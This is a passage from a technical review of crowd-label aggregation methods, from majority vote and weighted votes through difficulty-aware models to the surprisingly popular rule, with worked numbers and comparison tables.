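The classifiers generally did worse until they had the answers to about half of the questions. Wang and Michoel measured how well each method ranked the questions, for example by how often it scored a random question with a yes answer above a random one with a no answer, so the results don't translate directly into percentage points of accuracy.

With a quarter of the lesions as training data, a linear classifier had to fit 24 weights to about 28 images. Counting each dermatologist's correct answers would have been a much simpler way to use the same answer key, because it estimates each weight separately rather than jointly. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against using flexible classifiers on small samples than against using answer keys. A user with a partial key can also combine it with the responses to the remaining questions, for instance by fixing the known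 answers in Dawid and Skene's method.

### Majority vote as the default

Majority vote has no weights to estimate, so it cannot overfit. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) say this is why it is surprisingly hard for more sophisticated rules to beat majority vote consistently. They cite Hastie and Kameda (2005), whose *The Robust Beauty of Majority Rules in Group Decisions* compared nine ways for a group to decide. Majority vote did about as well as averaging everyone's numerical judgments, which requires much more from each member.

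Nakawake's (2017) doctoral thesis on majority rule and collective intelligence, *多数決と集合知*, describes and repeats Hastie and Kameda's simulation. Each simulated person chose among ten options whose values had a standard deviation of 30. Each person saw three imperfect clues to each value, perceived them with some further error, and weighted them differently from the others. The group took the most popular option. Over 100 rounds, Hastie and Kameda measured how far the chosen option fell short of the best one.

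| Rule | Average shortfall, five members | Average shortfall, twelve members |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular option | 4.80 | 4.15 |
| Best member's choice | 5.29 | 4.76 |
| Random member's choice | 7.00 | 7.09 |

The best member here was whoever did best over the same 100 rounds. This favoured the best member, since a real group would have to identify that person in advance, but the vote still did better. Cognition and Culture's *Long live the majority!*, a summary of the study, reports that the best member also did not beat the vote in any condition of an experiment with psychology students. It notes that the participants were about equally expert, which favours the vote.

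Nakawake found that the result depends on the size of the perception error, whose standard deviation Hastie and Kameda had fixed at 20. When Nakawake reduced it below 15, the best member did better than the vote, both in groups of five and in groups of twelve. With less private noise, the members' judgments are more alike, so voting has fewer independent errors to cancel. The vote therefore beats the best member in some settings but not all. Beating the best member is also a weaker result than beating a weighted vote, since a weighted vote can favour good members without ignoring everyone else.

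### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have long had the same problem when combining numerical forecasts, such as those of next year's inflation. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) traces the puzzle's name to Stock and Watson, who used it in 2004 for the repeated finding that simple combinations outperform sophisticated ones that adapt to past data. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports that simple averages still often do better.

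Errors in estimating the weights can cancel the benefit of weighting. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have independent errors with variances 1 and 1.5. The best weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which give a combined error variance of 0.6. A simple average gives 0.625, only 4% more. If the estimated weight on the first forecast misses 0.6 by $e$, the variance rises by $2.5e^2$. A standard error of 0.1 is enough to cancel the advantage of weighting, and getting it that low takes about 23 past forecasts from each source. Smith and Wallis gave this explanation in 2009. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) summarises it by saying that a simple average can beat estimated weights when the best weights are close to equal.

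The review also describes a 2016 analysis that treats the weights as random. Combining unbiased forecasts with such weights can produce a biased one, since the weights and the forecasts may depend on the same data. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* also mentions changes in the economy, which make past performance a poor guide to future performance. Votes have a similar problem when workers' accuracy varies with the task and over time, as it did for the commercial workers in the previous section.

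*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) puts more emphasis on how researchers compare the forecasts. Two combinations of the same models share the uncertainty in those models, and that uncertainty can easily hide even large differences caused by the weights. If a study finds no benefit from weighting, then, that is only weak evidence that there is none.

Recent results on combining forecasts are mixed. In *The Simulacrum* (2026), a neural network trained to combine two kinds of forecast beat their simple average in only about 49% to 59% of cases, depending on the dataset. But *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) found that fixed equal weights did worse than most other combinations, both in simulations and with real weather forecasts. The analogy with votes is imperfect because even a small error in a weight changes a numerical forecast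 slightly, while most small errors don't change a yes-or-no verdict.

### Shrinkage and other safeguards

The usual remedy is *shrinkage*, which moves each estimated weight part of the way towards the average weight $\bar w$:

$$\tilde w_j=\bar w+\lambda(\hat w_j-\bar w),\qquad \lambda=\frac{s^2}{s^2+v}.$$

Here $v$ is the average variance of the estimates and $s^2$ is again the variance of the correct weights. For the group with competences from 0.8 to 0.6, $\lambda$ is 0.19 with ten scored items and 0.71 with 100, so the estimated differences between weights should be shrunk to about a fifth of their size with ten items and to about 70% with 100. Since $s^2$ is unknown, one can estimate it by subtracting $v$ from the variance of the estimated weights, but this estimate is very noisy in a crowd of five.

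Prior beliefs about competence have a similar effect. If competences follow a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, Berend and Kontorovich prove that the best weight for a respondent with $k$ correct answers out of $m$ is

$$\ln\frac{\alpha+k}{\beta+m-k}.$$

The parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ act as counts of imaginary right and wrong answers, and both their ratio and their total matter. Add-one smoothing, with $\alpha=\beta=1$, pulls every competence estimate towards 0.5, the level of guessing, which does little to make the weights more equal. Setting $\alpha=7$ and $\beta=3$ pulls the estimates towards 0.7 instead. The respondents who got eight, seven and six items right then have odds of 3, 2.33 and 1.86, so the first no longer outvotes the other two together. Averaged over all possible scores, this prior raises accuracy from 71.9% to 76.3% for the three equal respondents,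 where weighting hurts, and lowers it only from 86.6% to 85.5% for the group with an expert, where weighting helps.

About one in 21 respondents with competence 0.7 gets four or fewer of ten items right by chance, and plug-in weights would then reverse that person's answers. The minimum weight of 1 in the Bayesian weighted average prevents this.

Pooling similar respondents leaves fewer weights to estimate. If 15 trainees with a common competence near 0.7 have each answered ten test items, the pooled estimate of that competence has a standard error of about 0.04, compared with 0.145 for an estimate from one trainee. The groups should be based on something other than test scores, such as training or experience, because grouping by score partly sorts people by luck. Pooling also hides any real differences within a group. In Li and colleagues' comparison, CBCC, which shares information within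 groups of workers, gained no more than methods without groups.

The most modest option is to drop only the clearly bad respondents and count everyone else equally. This can help considerably. In an earlier example, adding two guessers to three good respondents lowered the accuracy of majority vote by more than six points. The cutoff has to be low, however, because a higher one also removes good respondents. Dropping everyone who gets ten or fewer of 20 test items right removes 59% of guessers but also 5% of respondents with competence 0.7, which would lower the accuracy of a group of five such respondents by about 1.2 points on average. Lowering the cutoff to eight reduces that loss to about 0.1 points but removes only a quarter of the guessers.

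## Question difficulty: when modelling the item changes the verdict

Most of the rules so far give a respondent the same weight on every item. But items differ in difficulty, and someone who misjudges a sharp photograph is probably less reliable than someone who misjudges a blurred one. Giving votes on easy items more weight does not change any verdict on its own, though it seems a natural way to account for this difference.

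### Why a common factor cancels

Suppose an aggregator multiplies every vote on item $i$ by the same positive factor $c_i$. The weighted sum becomes

$$\sum_j c_i w_j x_{ij}=c_i\sum_j w_j x_{ij},$$

which has the same sign as before. Difficulty can change a verdict only by changing the weights relative to one another, or relative to some term that the factor does not multiply.

This applies to GLAD, one of the methods in the earlier comparisons. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, set the log-odds of a correct answer equal to the respondent's ability $\alpha_j$ times the item's ease $\beta_i$. A guesser has an ability of zero, and ease is always positive. As ease approaches zero, everyone's accuracy approaches 50%. If a share $\pi$ of the items have the answer yes, the log-odds that the answer to item $i$ is yes are

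$$\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}+\beta_i\sum_j\alpha_j x_{ij}.$$

When the two answers are equally likely beforehand, the first term is zero and $\beta_i$ cancels. GLAD's verdict is then an ordinary weighted vote, with the same weights $\alpha_j$ on every item, and ease affects only how confident the verdict is. When one answer is more likely beforehand, ease can change the verdict. If one item in five has the answer yes, the first term is −1.39. Weighted votes that sum to 2 in favour of yes then give a verdict of yes on an item of ease 1, but no on an item of ease 0.5.

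Ease also affects the estimates of ability. Let $c_{ij}$ be the current probability that respondent $j$ answered item $i$ correctly. Leaving priors aside, the fitted ability satisfies

$$\sum_i\beta_i\left[c_{ij}-\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_j\beta_i}}\right]=0,$$

where the sum covers the items that $j$ answered. The bracket compares $j$'s result with what someone of that ability should achieve on that item, so a mistake on a hard item costs little. Take two respondents of ability 1, one of whom sees only items of ease 2 and the other only items of ease 0.5. The first is right 88% of the time and the second 62%. A one-coin model would give them weights of 2.0 and 0.5, while GLAD, if it knew the ease of each item, would give them equal weights.

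A simulation by Whitehill and colleagues shows how much modelling question difficulty can help. Fifty labelers judged 1,000 images, half of them easy and half hard. Everyone was right on the easy images. On the hard ones, good labelers were right 95% of the time and bad labelers 54%. Majority vote was wrong on 11.2% of the images, Dawid-Skene on 8.4% and GLAD on 4.5%. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad labelers as 25 to 1, but majority vote would then make practically no errors. With the ratio reversed, giving two good labelers and 48 bad ones, majority vote would be wrong on about 10% of the images, close to the published figure.

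Over all the images, good labelers are right 97.5% of the time and bad ones 77%, so their log-odds weights are 3.66 and 1.21, a ratio of three to one. On the hard images alone, the weights are 2.94 and 0.16, a ratio of eighteen to one. The easy images make the bad labelers look much more useful than they are on the images where people disagree. GLAD can produce better weights because it can attribute the unanimous answers to the images being easy and estimate ability mainly from the hard images, though its relative weights are still the same on every image.

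On real data, Whitehill and colleagues tested GLAD on 160 photographs of smiles, which online workers labelled as spontaneous or social. GLAD matched two experts' labels on 125 photographs and majority vote matched them on 115. This difference would be statistically significant on a sign test if GLAD got at most five photographs wrong that majority vote got right. The comparison did not include a version of GLAD without the ease parameter, so the gain may have come entirely from weighting the workers.

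### When hard items need different weights

Suppose a strong respondent is right 90% of the time on easy items and 80% on hard ones, while three weak respondents are each right 80% of the time on easy items and 50% on hard ones. On an easy item, the strong respondent has a weight of 2.20 and the weak ones have 1.39 each, or 4.16 together, so the weak respondents win if all three disagree with the strong one. On a hard item, the strong respondent has a weight of 1.39 and the weak ones have zero, so the strong respondent's answer decides the verdict. GLAD cannot represent this group, because the hard items would need an ease of zero for the weak respondents to be guessing, and then the strong respondent would be guessing too.

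The next table shows the accuracy of four rules, assuming that competences are known and that half the items are hard.

| Rule | Easy items | Hard items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, ties settled by coin toss | 92.0% | 61.3% | 76.6% |
| Log-odds weights from average accuracy | 94.4% | 72.5% | 83.5% |
| Always follow the strong respondent | 90.0% | 80.0% | 85.0% |
| Separate weights for easy and hard items | 94.4% | 80.0% | 87.2% |

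No rule that ignores difficulty can exceed 85.0% here. Knowing which items are hard therefore adds 2.2 points, much less than the 8.4 points that the best fixed weights add over majority vote. The log-odds rule with average accuracies is not the best fixed rule because differences in difficulty make the respondents' errors correlated, which a later section covers.

One way to let the relative weights vary is to subtract difficulty from ability instead of multiplying. The Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, sets the log-odds of a correct answer to $\theta_j-b_i$, where $\theta_j$ is ability and $b_i$ is difficulty. The weighted sum is then

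$$\sum_j(\theta_j-b_i)x_{ij}=\sum_j\theta_j x_{ij}-b_i\sum_j x_{ij}.$$

The last sum is the majority's lead, so difficulty no longer cancels. On a very easy item, $b_i$ is a large negative number and the rule approaches majority vote. As difficulty rises, the lead matters less and differences in ability matter more. With abilities of 2.2 for the strong respondent and 1.4 for each of three weak ones, the strong one's vote outweighs the other three combined once difficulty exceeds 1. Above 1.4, the weak respondents are less accurate than chance under the model, so their votes are reversed, which is a mistake if they are in fact guessing.

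DARE, a model from Bachrach, Minka and colleagues (2012), in *How To Grade a Test Without Knowing the Answers*, avoids this by separating knowing from guessing. A participant of ability $a_j$ knows the answer to a question of difficulty $d_i$ with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{\tau_i}(a_j-d_i))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\tau_i$ measures how sharply the question separates strong participants from weak ones. Anyone who does not know picks an option at random. For a yes-or-no question, the chance of a correct answer is therefore

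$$p_{ij}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\Phi\big(\sqrt{\tau_i}(a_j-d_i)\big),$$

which never falls below one half. With $\tau_i=1$, take a strong participant of ability 1 and weak ones of ability 0. At difficulty −1, two weak participants outvote the strong one. At difficulty 2, the strong one outvotes six of them.

Bachrach and colleagues also tested versions of DARE with one part removed, using 120 people's answers to the intelligence test from the Crowd IQ study. The version with difficulty alone is equivalent to majority vote, because it treats all participants as equally able and so gives every vote on a question the same weight. The version with ability alone did better, and the full model did best in random crowds of various sizes. With all 120 people, the full model got 46 of the 60 puzzles right. These puzzles vary a great deal in difficulty, which favours DARE, and Bachrach and colleagues note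 that paid labelling tasks may vary less. On 369 yes-or-no judgments of search results, DARE got 210 right and majority vote 206. A net gain of four is too small to pass the sign test, however many items the two methods disagreed on.

A simpler approach is to sort the items into two groups and learn separate weights for each. Mandal, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Spectral Clustering for Crowdsourcing with Inherently Distinct Task Types*, prove that a single set of weights can reduce error at a slower exponential rate than separate sets, even when all the competences are known. Their model, unlike Rasch's, allows one person to be better than another on easy items and worse on hard ones.

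### Items that a vote can improve

An item's difficulty also limits how much voting can improve accuracy on it, with or without weights. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, Carragher and Hancock (2026) asked 113 people to judge whether each of 80 pairs of photographs showed the same person. Participants answered on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same", and the researchers averaged the answers of every possible crowd of three. Individuals were right 81.8% of the time on their first attempt, compared with 88.5% for crowds of three. The largest improvements were on pairs that about 70% of individuals got right.

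The background section's formula for adding two voters predicts roughly this pattern. If everyone has the same chance $p$ of being right on an item, a majority of three improves on one respondent by $p(1-p)(2p-1)$. The improvement is 2.5 percentage points when $p$ is 55%, 8.4 at 70%, 9.6 at 80% and 4.3 at 95%, and it peaks at 79%. It is small on the easiest items because almost everyone already gets them right, and on the hardest because the votes split nearly evenly. Larger crowds can resolve closer splits, so the peak moves down to 76% with five respondents and 68% with 21. The peak in the face-matching study was somewhat lower than the formula gives for three, but the crowds there averaged graded answers instead of counting votes. Participants also became more inclined to answer "same" as the session went on, which distorted the gains on individual pairs. Carragher and Hancock found a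 similar pattern in a second experiment, where the repetitions were a week apart and there was less of this drift.

The formula ignores differences between people, which matter most on hard items. In the example of one strong and three weak respondents, average accuracy on hard items is 57.5%, and majority vote raises it only to 61.3%. Weighting reaches 80% because one person usually knows the answer, despite the low average. If everyone were right 57.5% of the time, no weighting could do better than majority vote. The next section covers a different problem, items that most respondents get wrong.

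### Telling a hard item from a weak respondent

A wrong answer could come from a hard item or a weak respondent. To tell which, an aggregator has to compare the respondent's other answers with other people's answers to the same item. Like several of the earlier methods, *Training Deep Neural Nets to Aggregate Crowdsourced Responses*, by Gaunt, Borsa and Bachrach, scores ability against a provisional answer sheet. It also measures an item's difficulty as the share of people whose answers don't match the sheet. If the sheet comes from majority vote, no yes-or-no item can have a difficulty above one half, so an item that 80% of people get wrong has the same difficulty score as one that 80% get right.

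The comparison also needs respondents who have answered a mix of items. If one group sees only hard items and another only easy ones, lower ability and greater difficulty explain the results equally well. Even if everyone answers every item, adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves the Rasch model's predictions unchanged, as does doubling every ability and halving every ease in GLAD. Priors fix the scale, but they do not replace the missing comparisons between groups that answered different items.

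Difficulty is much harder to estimate than ability because each item usually has few answers. Suppose respondents are right 90% of the time on easy items and 60% on hard ones. With three answers per item, 73% of easy items get a unanimous vote, but so do 28% of hard ones, so treating unanimous items as easy misclassifies more than a quarter of each kind. With 20 answers per item, calling an item easy when at least 16 agree misclassifies only about 5% of each kind.

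Mandal and colleagues pool information across items instead. For every pair of items, they count the respondents who gave both the same answer and subtract those who gave different answers. Pairs of easy items tend to have large positive or negative scores, while hard items produce mostly noise. The table's main pattern, its principal eigenvector, therefore usually has larger entries for easy items, and the method separates easy items from hard ones at the average entry size. They prove that the number of respondents needed for a perfect split grows only with the logarithm of the number of items, provided everyone answers every item. Splitting the items before aggregating the answers improved accuracy on most of the public datasets they tried.

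An estimate of difficulty also helps decide how many answers to buy. Suppose one keeps asking until the leading answer has a 95% probability of being correct. If respondents are known to be right 80% of the time on an item, this takes a lead of three votes and about five answers on average. If they are right 60% of the time, it takes a lead of eight and about 37 answers. An item's ease therefore affects the budget even though it cancels out of GLAD's verdict. In a simulation in *Confident in the Crowd* (2021), methods that collect answers until they reach a set confidence lost accuracy more slowly than others as questions became harder. The paper suggests that this is because they used more workers on harder questions.

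### When the extra parameters pay

Modelling every item leaves little data for each estimate, as the product descriptions in the earlier comparison show. They have 24,945 answers from 176 workers, or about 142 answers per worker but only three per item. A one-coin model estimates 176 competences, and GLAD adds 8,315 ease values, one for each item. Collecting more items does not improve the ease estimates, because each new item has its own ease to estimate, so improving them requires more answers per item.

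In the 19-dataset comparison by Li and colleagues, GLAD was hardly more accurate on average than ZenCrowd, which ignores difficulty. GLAD also took more than three hours on a dataset with 569,000 answers, where majority vote took 3.5 seconds.

Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues compared methods on 16 yes-or-no datasets in *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (2026). The table shows average balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on yes items and no items. Their model, CC-Rasch, extends the Rasch model by giving each respondent and each item separate values for yes and no.

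| Datasets | Majority | GLAD | Dawid-Skene | CC-Rasch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 80.9% | 81.2% | 84.4% | 84.7% |
| 11 with at least ten answers per item | 80.1% | 81.3% | 85.1% | 85.3% |
| 2 with fewer than five answers per item | 78.6% | 73.2% | 78.5% | 79.3% |

GLAD did slightly better than majority vote where answers were plentiful but 5.4 points worse where they were scarce. Two datasets are weak evidence for a general threshold. On the product descriptions, GLAD found only 51.8% of the items with the rarer answer, compared with 61.3% for majority vote, but had a higher F1 score, which also penalises false alarms. CC-Rasch was at most 0.8 points ahead of Dawid-Skene, which also allows each person two accuracies but ignores difficulty. On average over all 16 datasets, CC-Rasch found 85.9% of the items with the rarer answer, compared with 81.1% for Dawid-Skene.

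A model that includes item difficulty can fit the answers better without being more accurate, because the better fit may change only the confidence of the verdicts. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) gives each item its own difficulty, discrimination and guessing parameters. This model passed tests of fit that the Dawid-Skene model failed, as one would expect when items differ.

When each item has only a handful of answers, it is easier to model a few groups of items than a separate difficulty for each item. Sometimes the groups can be identified beforehand. Mandal and colleagues give the example of chest scans, where the size and shape of a nodule and the resolution of the image affect how reliably radiologists can label it. One can then estimate each person's competence separately for each group, provided everyone has answered enough items in it. Fitting a method separately to each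 batch of similar tasks, as on the commercial platform described earlier, also avoids estimating the difficulty of individual items.

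## Errors that are not uniform

Errors are *uniform* when a respondent who is wrong is equally likely to give any of the wrong answers. On a question with eight options, someone with competence 0.65 would then choose each wrong option 5% of the time. A yes-or-no item has only one wrong answer, so errors on it are always uniform in this sense, but they can be uneven in other ways. A respondent may make more mistakes on items whose correct answer is no than on items whose correct answer is yes, or know one kind of item better than another, and some items mislead most of the crowd.

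A model that assumes uniform guessing among eight options, as the Crowd IQ aggregator does, can be badly wrong when one wrong answer is popular. Suppose 14 participants each know the answer to a puzzle with probability 0.54. Six choose the same wrong option, four choose the right one, and the other four are spread across the remaining options. Under uniform guessing, each vote multiplies the odds of its option by about ten, so the two extra votes favour the wrong option by 108 to 1. If the model instead assumed that half of all guessers pick that option, the same votes would favour the right one by about 65 to 1. Bachrach and colleagues, who suggested allowing for uneven wrong answers, found that both of their rules became less accurate in the largest crowds of participants with IQs of 80 to 90, perhaps because popular wrong answers outvoted the right ones.

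Ai and colleagues looked for the same pattern in four language models answering four-option exam questions. They selected 13,886 questions on which at least two models chose the same wrong option. Majority vote was right on 17.2% of these, and weights learned without an answer key were right on 24.8%. The selection explains much of this gain, because when two of the four models share a wrong answer, the right answer gets at most two votes and majority vote can at best tie. Any sensible way of breaking ties will therefore beat majority vote.

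### The two-coin model

The two-coin model, which is Dawid and Skene's general model applied to yes-or-no items, gives respondent $j$ an accuracy $s_j$ on yes items and an accuracy $t_j$ on no items. *Error Rate Bounds in Crowdsourcing Models* (2013) uses the medical terms for them, sensitivity and specificity. By Bayes' theorem, a yes and a no from this respondent have the weights

$$\text{yes: }\ln\frac{s_j}{1-t_j},\qquad \text{no: }\ln\frac{t_j}{1-s_j}.$$

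A respondent might say yes to 95% of the items whose answer is yes, but say no to only 55% of those whose answer is no. A yes from this person has a weight of $\ln(0.95/0.45)=0.75$, and a no has a weight of $\ln(0.55/0.05)=2.40$. The no is much stronger evidence because this person rarely says no when the answer is yes. If half the items have the answer yes, the respondent is right 75% of the time, and a one-coin model would give both responses a weight of 1.10.

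The two-coin rule is still a weighted vote, but with a movable threshold. With $\pi$ as the share of yes items, the log-odds of yes are

$$\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}+\sum_j \frac{x_{ij}}{2}\left[\ln\frac{s_j}{1-s_j}+\ln\frac{t_j}{1-t_j}\right]+\frac12\sum_j\ln\frac{s_j(1-s_j)}{t_j(1-t_j)}.$$

Each respondent's weight is the average of the two log-odds. The last sum depends only on who voted, not on how they voted, and it corrects for their bias.

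Li and Yu warn that Dawid and Skene's full error tables often overfit small datasets. Even the two-coin model's two accuracies per person can be too many to estimate well if one answer is rare. If someone answers 50 items and the correct answer is yes for 10% of them, their accuracy on yes items must be estimated from only five answers. If that accuracy is 0.7, the estimate has a standard error of 0.20, even with a complete answer key.

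### A shared bias towards yes

If five independent respondents all have the accuracies in the example, the two-coin sum for $k$ yes votes is $0.75k-2.40(5-k)$, which is positive only if at least four of them say yes.

| Rule | Yes items | No items | All items, half of them yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote: three yes votes needed | 99.9% | 59.3% | 79.6% |
| Learned threshold: four yes votes needed | 97.7% | 86.9% | 92.3% |

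The gain over majority vote is 12.7 points, even though all the voters are equally good and get the same weight. Earlier results showing that majority vote is optimal do not apply here because they rest on the assumption that voters are equally accurate on yes and no items.

With a stronger bias, majority vote gets worse as the crowd grows. If specificity is 45% instead of 55%, each respondent says yes to 55% of the no items, and a very large crowd will have a yes majority on every item. But the share of yes votes will be about 95% on yes items and 55% on no items, so any threshold between those shares will sort the items almost perfectly. Learning one threshold for the whole crowd also takes far fewer known answers than learning a weight for every person.

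How often a respondent says yes does not by itself reveal a bias, because it also depends on how many items have yes as the correct answer. The respondent in the example says yes to 70% of a balanced set of items. An unbiased respondent of competence 0.9 also says yes to 70% of items when yes is correct for 75% of them. Comparing respondents on the same items is more informative. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three language models judged the same assertions and passed 41.7%, 53.6% and 63.5% of them, so at most one model can have passed the correct share.

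The benchmark uses a majority verdict to reduce the effect of any one judge's strictness. This works if the judges' biases differ. Suppose one judge has the lenient accuracies above, a second has them reversed, and a third is right 75% of the time on both answers. Their majority is right 86.4% of the time, compared with 78.4% for three lenient judges. The benchmark reports high agreement between its judges, which shows that their verdicts are consistent, but judges with the same bias would also agree.

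Language models do share some biases. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models judged whether other models' outputs were valid, and their majority caught only 19.2% of the invalid ones. Allowing a minority of the judges to reject an output raised this to 30.9%, with 95.5% of valid outputs still accepted. Letting four votes reject an output also reduced the largest error in scoring six models, from 14.8% with the majority rule to 2.8%, after the researchers had repaired missing data. But a model's overall score can be accurate because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected outputs cancel out. If judges catch 30.9% of invalid outputs and accept 95.5% of valid ones, these mistakes cancel exactly when about 94% of outputs are valid, even though the judges accept more than two thirds of the invalid ones.

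Respondents can also be biased towards a position on the page. On a task with two options, Ai and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 chose option A 76% of the time and a small Qwen model chose it 21% of the time, while four stronger models chose it between 49% and 56% of the time. Shuffling the options separately for each respondent turns a shared position bias into independent errors. If the five respondents above were biased towards option A rather than towards yes, shuffling would raise the accuracy of their majority from 79.6% to 89.6% without any learning.

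Human crowds show similar biases. *A Design Calculus for δ-margin Majority Voting* (2021) reports an average accuracy of 63.6% for 39 online workers who all labelled the same 108 bird photographs, a collection called Bluebirds. This appears, from its size, to be the set that the earlier comparison lists as photographs of ducks. If errors were independent and equally likely on both answers, a majority of 39 such workers would be right about 96% of the time, but it was right only 76% of the time. In the earlier comparison, Dawid-Skene did much better on these photographs than iterative weighting, but the two methods differ in more than the number of accuracies per person. *Dense Limit of the Dawid-Skene Model for Crowdsourcing* (2018) makes a cleaner comparison, between one-coin and two-coin versions of the same algorithms, and the two-coin versions did significantly better on the photographs.

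Purificato and colleagues' rule that treated all workers alike was in effect a threshold of this kind. It used the true accuracies, so a learned threshold would probably have gained slightly less.

### A few experts, or experts on a few items

Gao and Zhou (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, construct one crowd in which majority vote fails and the one-coin form of Dawid-Skene succeeds, and another in which the one-coin form does worse than majority vote.

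The first crowd has $n$ workers, of whom about $n^\delta$ are experts who are always right. The rest are *spammers*, who guess at random. As the crowd grows, majority vote's error rate approaches zero if $\delta$ is above one half, 15.9% if it equals one half, and 50% if it is below. Among 10,000 workers, 100 experts give the right answer a lead of 100 votes. The 9,900 spammers typically produce a lead of about 100 votes for one answer or the other, so they outvote the experts on about 16% of items. With only ten experts, majority vote is wrong 46% of the time.

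Dawid-Skene can find the experts because they always agree with one another, while a spammer agrees with anyone half the time. Gao and Zhou prove that Dawid-Skene's error rate is at most $\exp(-Cn^\delta)$ for some constant $C$, if the table of answers is large enough. For 100 workers, the theorem requires well over 100,000 items, each answered by every worker. Smaller tables may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not cover them. Platforms that screen their workers should seldom have a crowd with so few competent members.

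In the second crowd, which Gao and Zhou credit to Nihar Shah, half the workers are right 80% of the time on common items and guess on rare ones. The other half do the reverse. About $\sqrt m$ of the $m$ items are rare. With 100 workers and 10,000 items, 100 items are rare, so the first half of the crowd has an overall accuracy of 79.7% and the second half 50.3%. The corresponding log-odds weights are 1.37 and 0.01. With these weights, the verdict on rare items depends almost entirely on the workers who are guessing.

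With these weights, the crowd gets about 44 of the 100 rare items wrong. Majority vote gets only about six of all 10,000 items wrong, because the votes of people who guess mostly cancel out. Both rules are more than 99.5% accurate overall, so someone who checked only that figure could easily miss the failure on rare items. Gao and Zhou prove that majority vote's error rate falls exponentially with the size of the crowd, while Dawid-Skene's has at least a 30% chance of being $1/(8\sqrt m)$ or higher.

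Estimating each worker's accuracy separately for items whose answer is yes and items whose answer is no does not solve this problem, because accuracy here depends on the kind of item rather than on its answer. If the kinds are known, the remedy is to score workers separately on each, much as with the batches of similar tasks on the commercial platform. If not, the method must also learn which kind each worker knows, and Gao and Zhou had no guarantee for such a method.

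### When most respondents are wrong

If most respondents get an item wrong, a vote with positive weights can still give the right answer, but only if the minority who answered correctly have more total weight than the majority. Three people of competence 0.9 have a total weight of 6.6 and can overrule seven of competence 0.6, who have 2.8. But if all ten have similar records, weights based on those records cannot help, however much data there is.

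Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask respondents for their own answer and for a prediction of the percentage of other people who will say yes. Their *surprisingly popular* rule needs no record of anyone's past answers and chooses the answer whose share of the votes exceeds the average prediction.

Their leading example is the question whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know Philadelphia is a large, historic city. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect most others to say yes. The predicted share of yes votes is therefore very high. The actual share is lower, so the rule correctly chooses no.

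The theory behind the rule treats each vote as a toss of a biased coin. Suppose 60% of people would vote yes if the correct answer were no, and 90% if it were yes. Everyone knows these two percentages but not which one applies. If the two answers are equally likely beforehand, someone who votes yes gives yes a 60% chance of being correct and predicts that 78% of people will vote yes. Someone who votes no gives yes a 20% chance and predicts 66%.

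| Correct answer | Actual yes votes | Average prediction | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 60% | 73% | Yes | No |
| Yes | 90% | 77% | Yes | Yes |

Each prediction is a mixture of 60% and 90%, so the average lies between them, and the correct answer always gets more votes than predicted. In effect, the rule replaces the 50% threshold of majority vote with the average prediction for each item. This threshold can correct a bias peculiar to a single question, unlike one learned from past items, which corrects a bias that persists across items.

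Asking people how confident they are does not provide the same information as asking them to predict how others will vote. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions with the same votes and confidences but different correct answers. On both, two thirds of people say yes with 67% confidence and one third say no with 83% confidence. On average, people predict 81% yes votes on the first question and 42% on the second. Only this difference shows that the correct answer is no to the first question and yes to the second.

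### Results of the surprisingly popular rule

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items in several studies, and it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. It made 48% fewer errors on questions that asked whether a state's most populous city was its capital, which invite the Philadelphia mistake. It made 14% fewer on 80 general knowledge questions, which the researchers had chosen using pilot surveys so that the majority would be wrong on about half of them. The studies are therefore good evidence that the rule can find the correct answer when only a minority gives it, but they don't show how often the majority is wrong on ordinary questions.

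The study of art prices found a bias that the questions were not designed to produce. Gallery professionals and students judged whether each of 90 works was worth more than $30,000. Because expensive works are rare, people sensibly guess low when unsure, but a majority vote counts this shared knowledge once for every respondent. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of answering correctly, while the professionals' majority was right only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule removed the bias by lowering the share of votes needed for a verdict of "expensive" to about 25%.

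The rule can fail if respondents lack the relevant evidence or can't predict other people's votes. When predictions are near 50%, it works like majority vote. This limited its effect on the general knowledge questions, where 81% of the average predictions lay between 40% and 60%, compared with 22% in the other studies. People who want a particular answer to win can also deliberately predict few votes for it. Prelec and colleagues suggest payments that reward honest answers and accurate predictions.

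Forecasts are a harder test. In *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) asked participants to predict sports results and American elections, and to estimate how many others would agree with them. In the last column of the table, a tie counts as half a correct forecast.

| Forecasts | Respondents | Majority | Surprisingly popular | Extra correct forecasts |
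|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | All students | 53.9% | 51.4% | −5.5 |
| 216 football games | Best scorers on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% | +2.5 |
| 110 election races | All online workers | 79.1% | 80.0% | +1 |
| 110 election races | Self-rated experts | 77.3% | 71.8% | −6 |
| 110 election races | Best scorers on a politics quiz | 79.5% | 82.7% | +3.5 |
| 465 basketball games | Mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% | +6.5 |

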